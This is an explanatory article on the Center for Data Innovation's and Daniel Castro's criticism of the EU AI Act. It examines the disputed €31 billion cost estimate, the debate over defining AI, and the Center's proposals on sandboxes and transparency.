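# Daniel Castro and the Center for Data Innovation on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

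## Who Daniel Castro and the Center are, and what the EU proposed in 2021

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Center for Data Innovation, a research group inside the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, has been one of the Act's most persistent critics. In its best-known contribution, a July 2021 report, the Center estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years, a figure the Commission rejected. Daniel Castro directed the Center while the EU negotiated the law, but his staff wrote most of what the Center published about it.

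### Castro, ITIF and the Center's analysts

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and Castro joined the following year. Castro had earlier checked information security at federal agencies for the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, according to the Wilson Center's profile *Daniel Castro*. At ITIF he became a vice president and founded the Center for Data Innovation. The Center works on data and AI policy and says in *About the Center* that it has staff in Washington, London and Brussels.

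ITIF (2025) announced on September 16 that Castro would succeed Atkinson as president, and ITIF (2026) confirmed that he took over on May 4. It is less clear whether he still runs the Center. ITIF wrote in May that he had "previously served" as its director, but the Center calls him both ITIF's president and the Center's current director in the biography beneath *EU Preparing for the Global AI Race*, an article he wrote with the analysts Benjamin Mueller and Gillian Diebold. He was a vice president of ITIF throughout the negotiations.

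The bylines matter because press coverage tends not to distinguish between the Center, ITIF and Castro. Eline Chivot, an analyst in Brussels, wrote the Center's submissions to the Commission in 2020, before there was a draft law. Mueller wrote the main texts of 2021, including the €31 billion report. He had been chief of staff at a financial technology company in London and holds a doctorate in international relations, according to ITIF's page *Benjamin Mueller*. In the Center for Data Innovation's list of publications for that summer, the pieces on the EU law are by Mueller, and a commentary on American antitrust regulators is by Castro. Patrick Grady, and after him Ayesha Bhatti, wrote many of the later texts. ITIF's *Data Innovation* page lists Bhatti as the Center's head of digital policy for the UK and the EU.

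### Who pays for the work

The July 2026 version of ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists everyone who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. Pfizer, Walmart, a railroad and several family foundations are also on the list. ITIF gives no amounts, so the list doesn't show how much of its budget comes from companies that the AI Act regulates. Because the list is from 2026, it also doesn't show who funded ITIF in 2021. For that earlier period, the Hewlett Foundation's page *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* records a grant of $100,000 over two years, awarded in November 2020.

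The EU's Transparency Register is a public database in which organizations that lobby EU institutions declare whom they represent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about the Center's entry. According to the group's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020), Google had declared in its own entry that it was a member of the Center, but the Center's entry did not mention Google or any other funder. The group considered this a clear breach of the register's code of conduct.

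A day after the cost report came out, the technology news site The Next Web published *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021). It reported that ITIF's board included government-affairs or policy staff from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Oracle and Qualcomm, among others, and advised reading the Center's warnings with "a Silicon Valley-sized grain of salt." Two years later, in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, Fortune journalist David Meyer (2023) quoted Castro as vice president of the "Microsoft/Amazon/Meta/Google/Apple-funded" ITIF. All five companies appear on ITIF's own 2026 list, Google under the name Alphabet.

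ITIF, however, calls itself an independent, nonpartisan research and educational institute in a statement of principles on its website, and cites an internal code of ethics that includes "editorial independence." It also says there that it believes innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that growth usually does best when companies, including large ones, compete under relatively few restrictions.

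These principles make the funding argument weaker than it looks. An organization that holds them would probably have opposed much of the AI Act whoever funded it, and donors may give to a think tank because it already agrees with them. The board list is a good reason to check the Center's numbers, but it can't prove that any of them are wrong. The Next Web called the arithmetic "fuzzy" and "cherry-picked" but didn't identify an error in it, though the Commission did try to.

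### The April 2021 draft

The Commission published its proposal on April 21, 2021, after consulting on a white paper from February 2020, as the law firm Hunton recounts in *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft was a horizontal law, meaning one set of rules would cover AI in every industry. The rules would vary in strictness depending on what people used a system for.

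The proposal banned a few uses of AI. Mueller's cost report, which ITIF published, summarizes them as AI that manipulates people subliminally, "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities, and real-time biometric surveillance by public authorities, such as live facial recognition in a city square.

The next category was high-risk uses, which were subject to nearly all of the law's requirements. These uses could affect people's safety or fundamental rights in areas such as critical infrastructure, education, hiring and the management of workers, access to credit and public services, policing, border control and the courts. The draft set light transparency duties for certain other systems, such as making clear to people using a chatbot that they were dealing with a machine. Most remaining software would have no new duties.

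Under the proposal, only some AI systems used in education would be high-risk. A system that grades students' exams would be, because a mark can decide whether a student gets into university. A system that plans the school timetable would not, even if it used equally sophisticated machine learning, because it only fits classes into rooms. A Commission official told the trade publication Tech Monitor in 2021 that it was "incorrect to assume" that every AI application in the listed areas would count as high-risk. How many would count became one of the main points in the dispute over the €31 billion figure.

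The company that develops the grading system and puts it on the market is its *provider*, and most of the work falls to the provider. In Mueller's summary, it must train the system on data that are complete, representative and free of errors. It must make the system accurate and secure, keep its workings traceable, and make sure that humans can oversee it. It also has to:

- set up a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for making sure that its products meet the legal requirements;
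- write and maintain detailed technical documentation;
- carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements;
- register the system in an EU database;
- monitor the system after the sale, and update the documentation and the assessment if it changes substantially;
- cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market.

The school is the *deployer* ("user" in the 2021 draft), the party that uses the system in its own work. It has far fewer duties than the provider, mainly to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's performance. A school that built its own grading software would be both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties.

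Companies that broke the rules risked fines of up to €30 million or 6 percent of annual turnover, according to Tech Monitor, with national regulators in charge of enforcement.

### What the Center wanted instead

Three years before the draft appeared, Castro and Joshua New, then his colleague at the Center, proposed an alternative in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (New and Castro 2018). They opposed any single framework for all algorithms. Instead, they wanted the regulators who already oversee banking, health care or transport to deal with algorithms in their own fields, and to act only where there was a specific harm to address.

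The standard they proposed for these regulators was *algorithmic accountability*. Whoever deploys an algorithm should have controls in place to verify that it works as intended, and to find and correct harmful outcomes. New and Castro call this party the operator. A border agency that screens travelers with an algorithm is an operator, and so is a company that uses AI to vet job applications. A developer who merely publishes an algorithm is not, and they would leave the developer alone, on the grounds that a biased algorithm hurts nobody until somebody applies it. (The word can mislead. Mueller's 2021 report uses "operators" for the companies that take high-risk systems to market, which are the Act's providers. In the 2018 paper an operator is what the Act calls a deployer.)

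Enforcement would begin once an algorithm had caused harm. The regulator would ask whether the operator had intended the harm or been negligent, and what the operator had done to prevent it. Sanctions would range from little or nothing for harmless mistakes to severe penalties for deliberate harm.

The draft Act puts most of the burden for the grading software on the company that made it, before any school can buy it. Under algorithmic accountability, the regulator would step in after students had received unfair marks and ask whether the school had checked the system properly. The school knows things the developer doesn't, such as how much a given exam counts, but it may be unable to examine the developer's training data. New and Castro address this indirectly. They argue that operators who face penalties for careless deployment will demand better products, and that developers will supply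 them.

Their case for restraint rests largely on incentives. A bank whose algorithm misjudges loan applicants loses money, so it has a strong reason to fix the algorithm without a regulator's help. In a section headed "Doing nothing is not the answer," they describe cases where this reasoning does not hold. A biased parole system hurts the prisoner but does almost no harm to the court system. An online jobs board might target its advertisements by zip code and end up favoring one race without the public, the regulator or the company noticing. By this reasoning, the grading system looks much more like the parole system than the bank, since the student suffers most of the harm from a wrong mark. Castro and the Commission could have agreed that grading needed some regulation, but disagreed about whom it should bind and when.

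In *New Report Proposes Policy Framework* (2018), ITIF's press release for the paper, Castro said that Europe had started down the path of drastic new regulation and that the danger was overregulation. The Center then made this argument directly to the European Commission. In *Response to the European Commission's Consultation on the White Paper*, Chivot (2020) objected that the Commission had embraced the precautionary principle, the idea that a developer must prove an innovation safe before anyone deploys it. She called its plan for conformity testing onerous and counterproductive. ITIF, the Center's parent organization, warned in a separate submission, *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission's White Paper* (2020), that a conformity regime would further weaken Europe's position in a race it was already losing.

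Some European officials had similar worries. At a conference the Center hosted in December 2020, Michel van Leeuwen, who directed AI policy at the Dutch justice ministry, pointed out that member states already had laws that applied to AI, such as labor law for recruitment tools. He thought more legal complexity would make enforcement harder. The Center's report on the event, *European AI Policy Conference*, summarizes his remarks. The speakers also included a policy director from Facebook.

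In the months before the draft, Castro (2021) ranked the EU behind the United States and China in *Who Is Winning the AI Race* and urged it to make its regulation friendlier to innovation. In the Center for Data Innovation's *EU Drops Behind in the Global AI Race* (2021), he said the biggest problem was that many Europeans saw AI as something "to be feared and constrained."

Mueller's statement on the proposal went out the day the proposal was due, while the Center was still expecting the Commission to publish it. Mueller (2021), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act Is a Threat to Europe's Digital Economy*, said the law would "kneecap" the European AI industry and asked for a light-touch framework that the EU could adapt "based on observed harms." He also accused the Commission of neglecting real threats such as mass surveillance and social control, an odd charge given that the draft banned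 social scoring and restricted live biometric surveillance. His tone had softened by August, when he agreed in *Feedback on the Artificial Intelligence Act proposed by the European Commission* that AI should be subject to "a well-designed regulatory framework" and suggested improvements to the text.

He gave Tech Monitor the most complete summary of the position that summer. He argued that EU law already protected workers and prohibited discrimination and the abuse of market power. Legislators should act if evidence showed that those laws did not suit AI, he said, but until then there was "no urgent need to rush to regulate." He proposed algorithmic accountability in place of the draft.

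The Commission, by contrast, argued in its 2020 white paper that existing rules on consumer protection, product safety and liability did not adequately cover the harms AI might cause, as Chivot reported in *Response to the European Commission's Roadmap on Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. It also expected regulation to help the industry, because it thought that people adopt technology they trust and that trust depends on protecting safety and fundamental rights. Mueller replied that there was no evidence of a "trust gap" holding European AI back. A Commission spokesperson also gave Tech Monitor a reason that didn't depend on trust, saying that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies and other actors."

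Mueller's proposal to wait for observed harms depends on somebody observing them, a weakness that New and Castro had described in 2018. A student with an unfair mark sees only that mark, and may never learn that the software treats a whole group of students the same way. Discrimination law helps only once someone finds the pattern, and documentation and testing before the software is sold are one way to find it sooner. Whether they are worth the cost is a separate question, which Mueller tried to answer in the July report.

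### From proposal to law

The proposal of April 21, 2021 needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Their negotiators announced a political deal on December 9, 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its duties were to apply in stages, with most of the high-risk rules due to start on August 2, 2026 or August 2, 2027. The European Commission noted these dates in November 2025, when it proposed the law that has since postponed them.

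## The 2021 estimate of €31 billion and the dispute over it

In late July 2021, three months after the Commission published its draft, Mueller estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. In the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he added that compliance would cost businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025. He wrote that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product and lose about 40 percent of its profit.

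Press accounts differ on what the €10.9 billion measures. Tech Monitor reported it as the amount by which AI investment would fall over five years. CNBC gave it as a yearly compliance cost, in a story that NorvanReports reprinted as *Europe’s proposed A.I. law could cost its economy $36 billion*. CNBC's version matches the press release and is the only one that fits the other numbers. A five-year loss of €10.9 billion would be about 6 percent of the AI investment forecast for that period, far below 20 percent.

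The figures were still in use in March 2026, when the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), repeated the 40 percent and the 20 percent in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* without mentioning Mueller. In the same article, she gave her own association's estimate as €3.3 billion a year.

### How the €31 billion adds up

Mueller took his main numbers from a study that the Commission had ordered from CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, started from an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They went through the five requirements in the Commission's 2020 white paper, listed the tasks that each one would create, and estimated the time for each task with the help of standard tables from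 Germany's statistical office. For one system, the yearly costs were:

- €2,763 for training data;
- €4,390 for documents and record-keeping;
- €3,627 for providing information;
- €7,764 for human oversight;
- €10,733 for robustness and accuracy.

That makes €29,277, or 17.22 percent of the €170,000. About €11,000 of it is staff time at €32 an hour, and most of the rest pays for security testing and a fifth of an extra employee.

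Renda and colleagues needed a forecast of AI investment to extend their estimate from one system to the whole EU. They had a low and a high forecast, and considered the high one more likely. In the high forecast, EU investment grows from €15.5 billion in 2021 to €66.3 billion in 2025. Investment over the five years totals €182 billion, and 17 percent of that is €31 billion.

This is almost certainly how Mueller got his total. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), a rebuttal from September of that year, reconstructs it the same way. The support study even contains the multiplication, in a table of costs at "100% coverage" whose values for 2021 to 2025 sum to €31.3 billion. (The match isn't perfect. The table has €11.4 billion for 2025, not €10.9 billion.)

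Coverage of 100 percent would mean a law that imposes the high-risk requirements on every AI system in Europe, on software that plans a school's timetable as well as software that grades its exams. Nobody had proposed such a law. Renda and colleagues used the table as an intermediate step and then made two adjustments.

They first subtracted business-as-usual costs, which a company would bear even without the law, such as testing whether its software works. This cut the estimated cost by 9 percent in the early years and 36 percent by 2025. They then assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. They separately estimated that a conformity assessment by an outside body would cost €16,800 to €23,000 per system. Mueller's €31 billion doesn't include that cost, so it is too low in this one respect.

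The table below shows how much each choice affects the estimate. The figures are rough calculations from the study's yearly values for 2021 to 2025, and the 35 percent row uses a share that Mueller later defended.

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Full 17 percent | Minus business-as-usual costs | Minus business-as-usual costs, plus conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion | €44.2 billion |
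| 35 percent | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion | €15.5 billion |
| 10 percent | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion | €4.4 billion |

The total depends far more on the share of AI spending counted as high-risk than on any other assumption. Lowering that share from 100 to 10 percent removes €28 billion, while the business-as-usual discount removes at most €7 billion. Under the reasonable assumptions most favorable to Mueller, which are a 35 percent share, no discount, and an outside assessment of every system, the total is €18 billion. With the other two assumptions unchanged, about 60 percent of all AI spending in Europe would have to be high-risk for the total to reach €31 billion.

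The sum also starts too early. It includes about €2.7 billion for 2021, but Renda and colleagues assumed the law would take effect in 2022.

### Ten percent or thirty-five

A Commission official quickly pointed out to Tech Monitor that Mueller had multiplied the percentage by all AI investment instead of only the investment in high-risk applications. Mueller replied that up to 35 percent of the European economy was exposed to the high-risk rules, and that the Commission had "arbitrarily" assumed its figure of 10 percent. He expected the share to rise because the draft's definitions were vague and regulators could add to the high-risk list.

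He had a point about the 10 percent. Renda and colleagues admitted that "the actual proportion is unknown" and would depend on the final definition. The Commission's own range, 5 to 15 percent, was also estimated before anyone had classified systems under the law. But if Mueller's reply is correct and the proportion is 35 percent rather than 100 percent, his total should have been about €11 billion.

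The 35 percent figure is also flawed. Mueller got it by adding up the economic output of whole sectors, which together produce about €3.4 trillion: education, finance and insurance, health, IT, technical and scientific activities, social work, and critical infrastructure. But some sectors use much more AI than others, so a sector's share of the economy isn't the same as its share of AI spending.

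Correcting for this does not weaken Mueller's case. Renda and colleagues weighted each sector by its output and by how many of its companies use AI. Their weights for the sectors on his list sum to about 40 percent, using water and electricity supply as a proxy for critical infrastructure. The weights are not spending data, but they suggest that 35 percent did not overstate how much AI these sectors use.

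The serious objection, which CEPS also raised, is that most AI in a "high-risk sector" may not be high-risk. Timetable software in a school and scheduling software in a hospital, for example, both fall within such sectors. If just over a quarter of the AI spending in Mueller's sectors went to high-risk systems, his 35 percent would fall to the Commission's 10 percent.

Counting sectors can also miss high-risk systems, such as AI that a supermarket chain uses to screen job applicants, because retail isn't on Mueller's list. The share could therefore be higher than 35 percent, though cases like this seem unlikely to bring it anywhere near 100.

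In September 2021 Mueller said that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk," according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), an excerpt from press coverage. That is right, and the €31 billion estimate fails because it leaves this fraction out, not because it overestimates it.

The predicted fall in investment has the same weakness. Mueller attributed it to the deterrent effect of compliance costs and warned of a "chilling effect", as quoted in PYMNTS's *EU’s AI Law Will Have ‘Chilling’ $36B Impact, Study Says*. A fall of almost 20 percent would be plausible if every AI project in Europe cost 17 percent more and budgets stayed the same, because companies could then afford about 15 percent less AI. But if only 10 percent of AI investment is high-risk, abandoning every high-risk project would reduce total investment by 10 percent. If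 the share is 35 percent, companies would have to abandon more than half of their high-risk investment to produce the predicted fall. Otherwise, the law would also have to deter investment in AI that it doesn't regulate, which is possible, but Mueller would need evidence for it.

### Business-as-usual costs

The Commission also objected that Mueller had ignored business-as-usual costs. The official said companies have to make their products accurate and robust anyway, or they couldn't sell them in a competitive market. Mueller answered that if the Commission believed this, it had undercut the case for its own law.

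This argument works only if companies already do everything the law requires. Renda and colleagues assumed that they do some of it, and capped the possible saving at half. A law that costs careful companies little can still change what careless ones do. CEPS pointed out that subtracting the costs of what companies already do is common practice in cost assessments.

A better reply would have been that the discount is mostly guesswork. Renda and colleagues had no data on what companies were already doing. They used an index of how data-intensive each sector was, assuming that more data-intensive sectors would be better prepared and that the others would catch up by certain percentages each year. It would be reasonable to drop the discount entirely, which would raise the five-year total from €2.4 billion to €3.1 billion at a 10 percent high-risk share.

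### The small firm and its €400,000

The €400,000 holds up better than the €31 billion, although Mueller applied it to the wrong company.

Providers of high-risk AI need a quality management system. To find out what one costs, Renda and colleagues interviewed Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips. In his example, a company with 100 employees brings one medical device to market. Without an existing quality management system, it would pay up to €330,050 at the start, about half to set up the system and most of the rest for audits, information security and product documents. It would then pay €71,400 a year, mainly for one full-time employee to look after the system. The researchers showed these estimates to a workshop of experts, and six of the eleven who responded thought they were the most realistic.

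The two amounts add up to €401,450. CEPS objected that its original numbers were "actually different" and that Mueller had probably just added them together. This is unfair to him, because Renda and colleagues did the same addition and gave a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for the first year of a company with 100 employees.

Mueller mistakenly applied the top of that range to a small business, which Tech Monitor describes as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. Renda and colleagues separately estimated €216,000 to €319,000 for a business with 50 employees. However, neither estimate includes the €29,277 per system for meeting the five requirements themselves.

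He was also imprecise about who would pay. The press release refers to an enterprise that "deploys" a high-risk system, but this cost falls on providers, who might pass some of it on in their prices.

Even after the corrections, the costs are heavy for a small company. If €400,000 is 40 percent of the company's profit, it makes a profit of €1 million a year, a margin of 10 percent on its turnover. Under the estimate for 50 employees, it would lose 22 to 32 percent of that profit in the first year and about 7 percent, or €71,400, in each later year. A company with half the margin would lose twice as large a share, and a start-up without any profit would have to find the money elsewhere.

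The Commission's response on this point was weak. The official called the €400,000 a "truly exceptional case," saying that most of the companies concerned already fell under product safety law and had quality management systems, so they would have no additional costs. But Renda and colleagues had estimated that a company with 50 employees and an existing system would still pay €159,000 to €202,000 to upgrade and maintain that system and bring one AI product to market. They also thought that small companies were less likely to have such a system, and that the initial expense might deter newcomers from developing high-risk AI.

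Mueller made the same argument in his reply. If established companies already have these systems, he said, the requirement protects them from new competitors. He suggested that the Commission reimburse companies for their costs if it believed there would be none. The Commission agreed that new companies needed support and pointed to its plan for funding and assistance.

### The wrong document

Mueller attributed the 17 percent and the €400,000 to the Commission's impact assessment. They come from the support study, which is a separate text by different people. CEPS noted that the page numbers he cited don't exist in the impact assessment. (Tech Monitor's account of this objection has its own mix-up, and names the European Investment Bank as the source of the study.)

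The two documents differ on costs. In August 2021, Meeri Haataja, who runs the Finnish company Saidot, and Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, explained in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* that the Commission had used the support study as its main source but deliberately left out some categories of cost. They thought it critical to distinguish the two documents, and listed this among several things the Center had apparently missed.

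Quality management was one of the costs the Commission left out. Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such systems, according to the press excerpt on ITIF's website. So Mueller attributed to the Commission an estimate of a cost it had refused to count. With the correct citation, he could have made the stronger complaint that the Commission ignored its own contractors' estimate of what quality management would cost.

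### What the critics conceded, and how Mueller answered

CEPS wrote that the real costs could be higher or lower, and that researchers could challenge both the 10 percent share and the estimates of compliance costs. The support study leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, and the cost of reaching the market late. Most of the experts at a workshop thought the study's rate of €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI. They also doubted the €10,000 allowed for testing in one of the study's comparisons.

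Some of the study's assumptions err in the other direction. Its combined total assumes that an outside body examines every high-risk system. Haataja and Bryson (2022) pointed out in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act and How we Could Make it Even Better* that the draft let the vast majority of providers assess their own systems. They supported the Act overall, but they too called some of its data requirements "completely implausible."

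For the €31 billion to be right at a 10 percent share, meeting the five requirements would have to cost about €290,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop, about ten times the study's estimate of €29,277. At a 35 percent share, it would have to cost more than €80,000, nearly three times the estimate. Lawyers and better-paid engineers might double the estimate, but multiplying it by ten would take much more than that.

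Mueller returned to the dispute in 2022 in *A New Study Lays Bare the Cost of the GDPR to Europe’s Economy*, complaining that supporters of regulation "ignore the costs and attempt to delegitimize those who raise them." Some of the reactions fit this description. The Next Web spent more space on ITIF's board members than on the calculation, and Haataja and Bryson introduced the Center as a "high-profile US lobbyist." But CEPS had published its own cost table and called the expense of quality management "indeed relevant," especially for small companies. It objected to a multiplication, which Mueller's essay doesn't defend.

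The essay offers a precedent instead. When the Commission proposed the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, it predicted savings of €2.3 billion a year for the European economy. Mueller cites three Oxford economists who later found that profits at the companies exposed to the law had fallen by an average of 8.1 percent. The precedent is a decent reason to distrust the Commission's optimism about the AI Act, but it can't show that the Act would cost €31 billion.

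### Later evidence on the disputed numbers

In *The AI Act*, a study by the consulting firm Intellera, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022) tested the 17 percent figure on a hypothetical AI provider with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. By the support study's method, which applies a percentage to the market value of AI, compliance would cost this company almost €4 million and occupy about 70 full-time employees, nearly half its staff. When they applied the percentage only to the company's spending on AI research and development, the cost fell to €611,000. When they instead added up the software and work the company would need, it fell to €301,200, or 1.3 percent of revenue.

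This is also a model, and Pellegrino and colleagues called for further research to check it against real companies. But it points to a flaw that Mueller inherited from the support study. Renda and colleagues calculated the 17 percent as a share of a system's development costs, then applied it to forecasts of the whole AI market. If a company develops a program once and sells it a thousand times, its sales can be far larger than its development costs, while much of the compliance work happens only once. For such companies, even the €3.1 billion in the table above may rest on too high a percentage. The €301,200 is not far below Mueller's €400,000, though it applies to a company three times the size of his small business.

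Start-ups expected similar costs. In a survey that the French site ActuIA summarized, half of the start-ups expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, and half didn't know whether they could afford it.

Estimates of AI investment depend heavily on the definition. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* put the EU's total for 2023 at €257 billion, eight times the €32 billion in the forecast that Mueller used. The OECD counts much more as investment, including corporate training, design and databases, so applying 17 percent to its total would make even less sense.

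The best evidence on the high-risk share came only in 2026, when the appliedAI Institute for Europe published *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*. Its researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from the public materials of 628 German start-ups and classified them under the final Act with a language model and legal reviewers. They could not settle the classification of 69 start-ups. Of the remaining 559, 142 (25.4 percent) had at least one high-risk use. This is well above the 5 to 15 percent the Commission had predicted, and the institute recommended that the EU revisit its assumptions.

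The comparison isn't quite fair to the Commission, which had predicted the share of high-risk AI applications, not companies. The average start-up in the sample had about four uses of AI, and a single high-risk use put it in the high-risk group. The share of high-risk uses is therefore probably lower than 25.4 percent, and German start-ups may not resemble the rest of the European market. Still, the result makes Mueller's suspicion of the 10 percent figure look reasonable. His own calculation, with a share of 25.4 percent and no discount for business-as-usual costs, gives about €8 billion over five years.

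## What the Center asked for during the negotiations, 2021 to 2023

The reach of the high-risk rules depended on the list of high-risk uses and on how the law defined AI. The Center took up the definition in December 2021. In *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued that the draft amounted to a law on software in general. Mikołaj Barczentewicz taught law at the University of Surrey.

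### The definition of AI

The draft defined an AI system as software that was developed with a technique listed in an annex and that generated outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by humans. Barczentewicz and Mueller thought the output condition excluded almost nothing. The list of techniques wasn't much narrower. It included machine learning, statistical methods, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches," and they asked what software isn't ultimately based on logic.

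The Center's best example is a school that writes an Excel macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. The macro looks up each postcode in a column of the spreadsheet and returns yes or no, which a secretary could do by hand. It uses a logical rule to meet an objective the school has set, so it is an AI system. It also helps determine who gets into the school, so it is high-risk. The school would need a quality management system, automatic logs, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for the macro.

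Another of their examples is weaker. They thought a bank's tool for finding a caller's case files would be high-risk because it relates to access to financial services. But the draft was aimed at systems such as credit scoring, which affect who gets a loan, and a tool that finds files doesn't determine that.

Barczentewicz and Mueller called the consequences "hidden costs" but didn't calculate them. Their numbers, including the €31 billion, come from Mueller's July report. They added an argument about who would pay. A small developer who writes custom software for schools might have to take each program through the whole procedure separately, and some schools would stick with low-tech solutions. An estimate based on existing companies also leaves out companies that never start because of the rules. Barczentewicz and Mueller expected such losses to "vastly outweigh" the costs in the support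 study but gave no evidence of their size. They were probably right that the estimates missed something. Forecasts of AI investment are unlikely to include Excel macros, so a law that treated macros as AI would create costs that neither Mueller nor his critics had counted.

They proposed limiting the definition to "black-box" machine learning, whose outputs humans can't understand or trace. This would exempt the school's macro, which uses no machine learning and follows a rule anyone can read. The law would still cover a neural network that scored applicants' essays. Alternatively, they suggested defining AI by its capabilities, for example as a system that autonomously makes decisions affecting its users' physical welfare. That wording would exempt the macro too, but it would also exempt the essay scorer, because a bad score does no physical harm. They can't have wanted this, since they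 also wrote that the law should cover judgments about job applications.

The black-box definition would not cover a formula that gives applicants extra points for their parents' profession, because the formula is readable, even though it is unfair. Barczentewicz and Mueller would regulate such decisions directly, whether or not they involve AI. They also conceded that their definition would penalize systems that are accurate and reliable but can't be explained.

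The Center made the black-box definition its main demand in January 2023. In *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral*, Grady (2023) argued that the Act penalized technologies that pose no new risks. To him, technology neutrality meant that a law should not favor or penalize one set of technologies over another. He wrote in the introduction on ITIF's website that lawmakers could still address risks that only AI creates. The Commission also called its definition technology-neutral, meaning that it treated all AI techniques alike. By that standard, Grady's definition is less neutral, because two grading programs that give identical marks would face different rules depending on how their developers built them.

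His wording also had problems. ITIF's *AI Act Should Be Tech Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation* (2023), the press release for the report, gives the proposed text, which covers machine learning "based on parameters unknown to the provider or user." The provider of a neural network knows every parameter, since they are numbers in a file, but can't explain why those numbers produce a particular mark. The user of a commercial product often doesn't know the parameters of even a simple regression model, so the text, read literally, could still cover the basic software that Grady wanted to exclude. The release also says that conformity assessments alone may cost up to €400,000, but that is the support study's figure for a quality management system.

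Grady said in the release that "poor legislation is worse than no legislation" and that the EU should revisit the whole law if it couldn't fix the scope.

Some people who wanted a stricter law shared the concern about scope. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, discussed the deal that Parliament, Council and Commission had reached in their negotiations, or trilogue, in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023). He wrote that the new definition, taken from the OECD, still described software and could cover the auto-sum function in Excel. He thought only the word "infers" weighed against that reading, and he hoped the law's recitals, its explanatory preamble, would narrow the definition. Recital 12 of the final Act does so by excluding systems that only execute rules defined by people. The school's macro is therefore outside the Act, but a machine-learning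 model isn't excluded merely because someone can read it.

### Sandboxes, transparency and subliminal techniques

The draft allowed member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies could test AI systems under supervision before selling them. In *EU's AI Regulatory Sandboxes Need Fixing* (October 2022), Grady called the sandboxes one of the Act's most promising features but thought companies would gain little from them as drafted. Member states didn't have to create any, and participants would get closer supervision without any relief from the rules.

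He proposed an experimentation clause that would let national authorities suspend parts of the Act or the GDPR, such as the Act's conformity assessment requirement, while a system was in the sandbox. His model was a German transport law that had allowed trials of automated shuttles and delivery vehicles. Such a waiver would be sensible for grading software if the marks in the trial didn't count, but his clause sets no condition to keep students from bearing the risk if they did.

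Grady also wanted sandboxes to admit foreign companies and objected to giving small companies priority. That objection is odd for the Center, which had argued since 2021 that the Act would hurt small companies most.

The Center asked for clearer transparency rules more than for lighter ones. Grady (2022), in *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability*, pointed out that the draft required users to be able to "interpret the system's output" without defining the phrase. Under that wording, a teacher might need to know how grading software arrived at a mark, or only what the mark means, and the provider would have to build something different in each case.

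The Center's objection to the ban on subliminal techniques was weaker. Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, cited a 2004 meta-analysis that found no statistically significant effect from such techniques, and noted that EU law already banned them in audiovisual advertising. He wanted companies to disclose them, and undisclosed uses to be treated as high-risk instead of banned. He warned that the ban would deter useful products, such as a wearable that reduces hunger with imperceptible vibrations. But the draft banned a technique only if it distorted someone's behavior in a way that caused or was likely to cause harm, so most of his examples would have been legal. The final Act kept the ban and extended it to manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*).

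Grady's wish to suspend parts of the GDPR fits the Center's low opinion of that law, whose costs Mueller had presented in April 2022 as a warning about the AI Act. Research on those costs gives Mueller some support. Decarolis and Firullo, in *Unlocking growth*, describe substantial recurring compliance costs and a slowdown in venture capital investment in data-driven industries. Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, are more cautious about the evidence and found significant flaws in some of the better-known papers. The comparison between the two laws is also limited, though it works better the more broadly AI is defined. The GDPR applies to almost every company that holds personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems.

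### General-purpose AI

The 2021 draft classified AI by its use, so a model without a specific use could not be high-risk. In 2022 France, which then held the Council presidency, proposed to cover "general-purpose AI," meaning systems that can do things like translate, recognize images or answer questions for many purposes. Providers would have to assess foreseeable misuse, carry out regular audits and register their systems.

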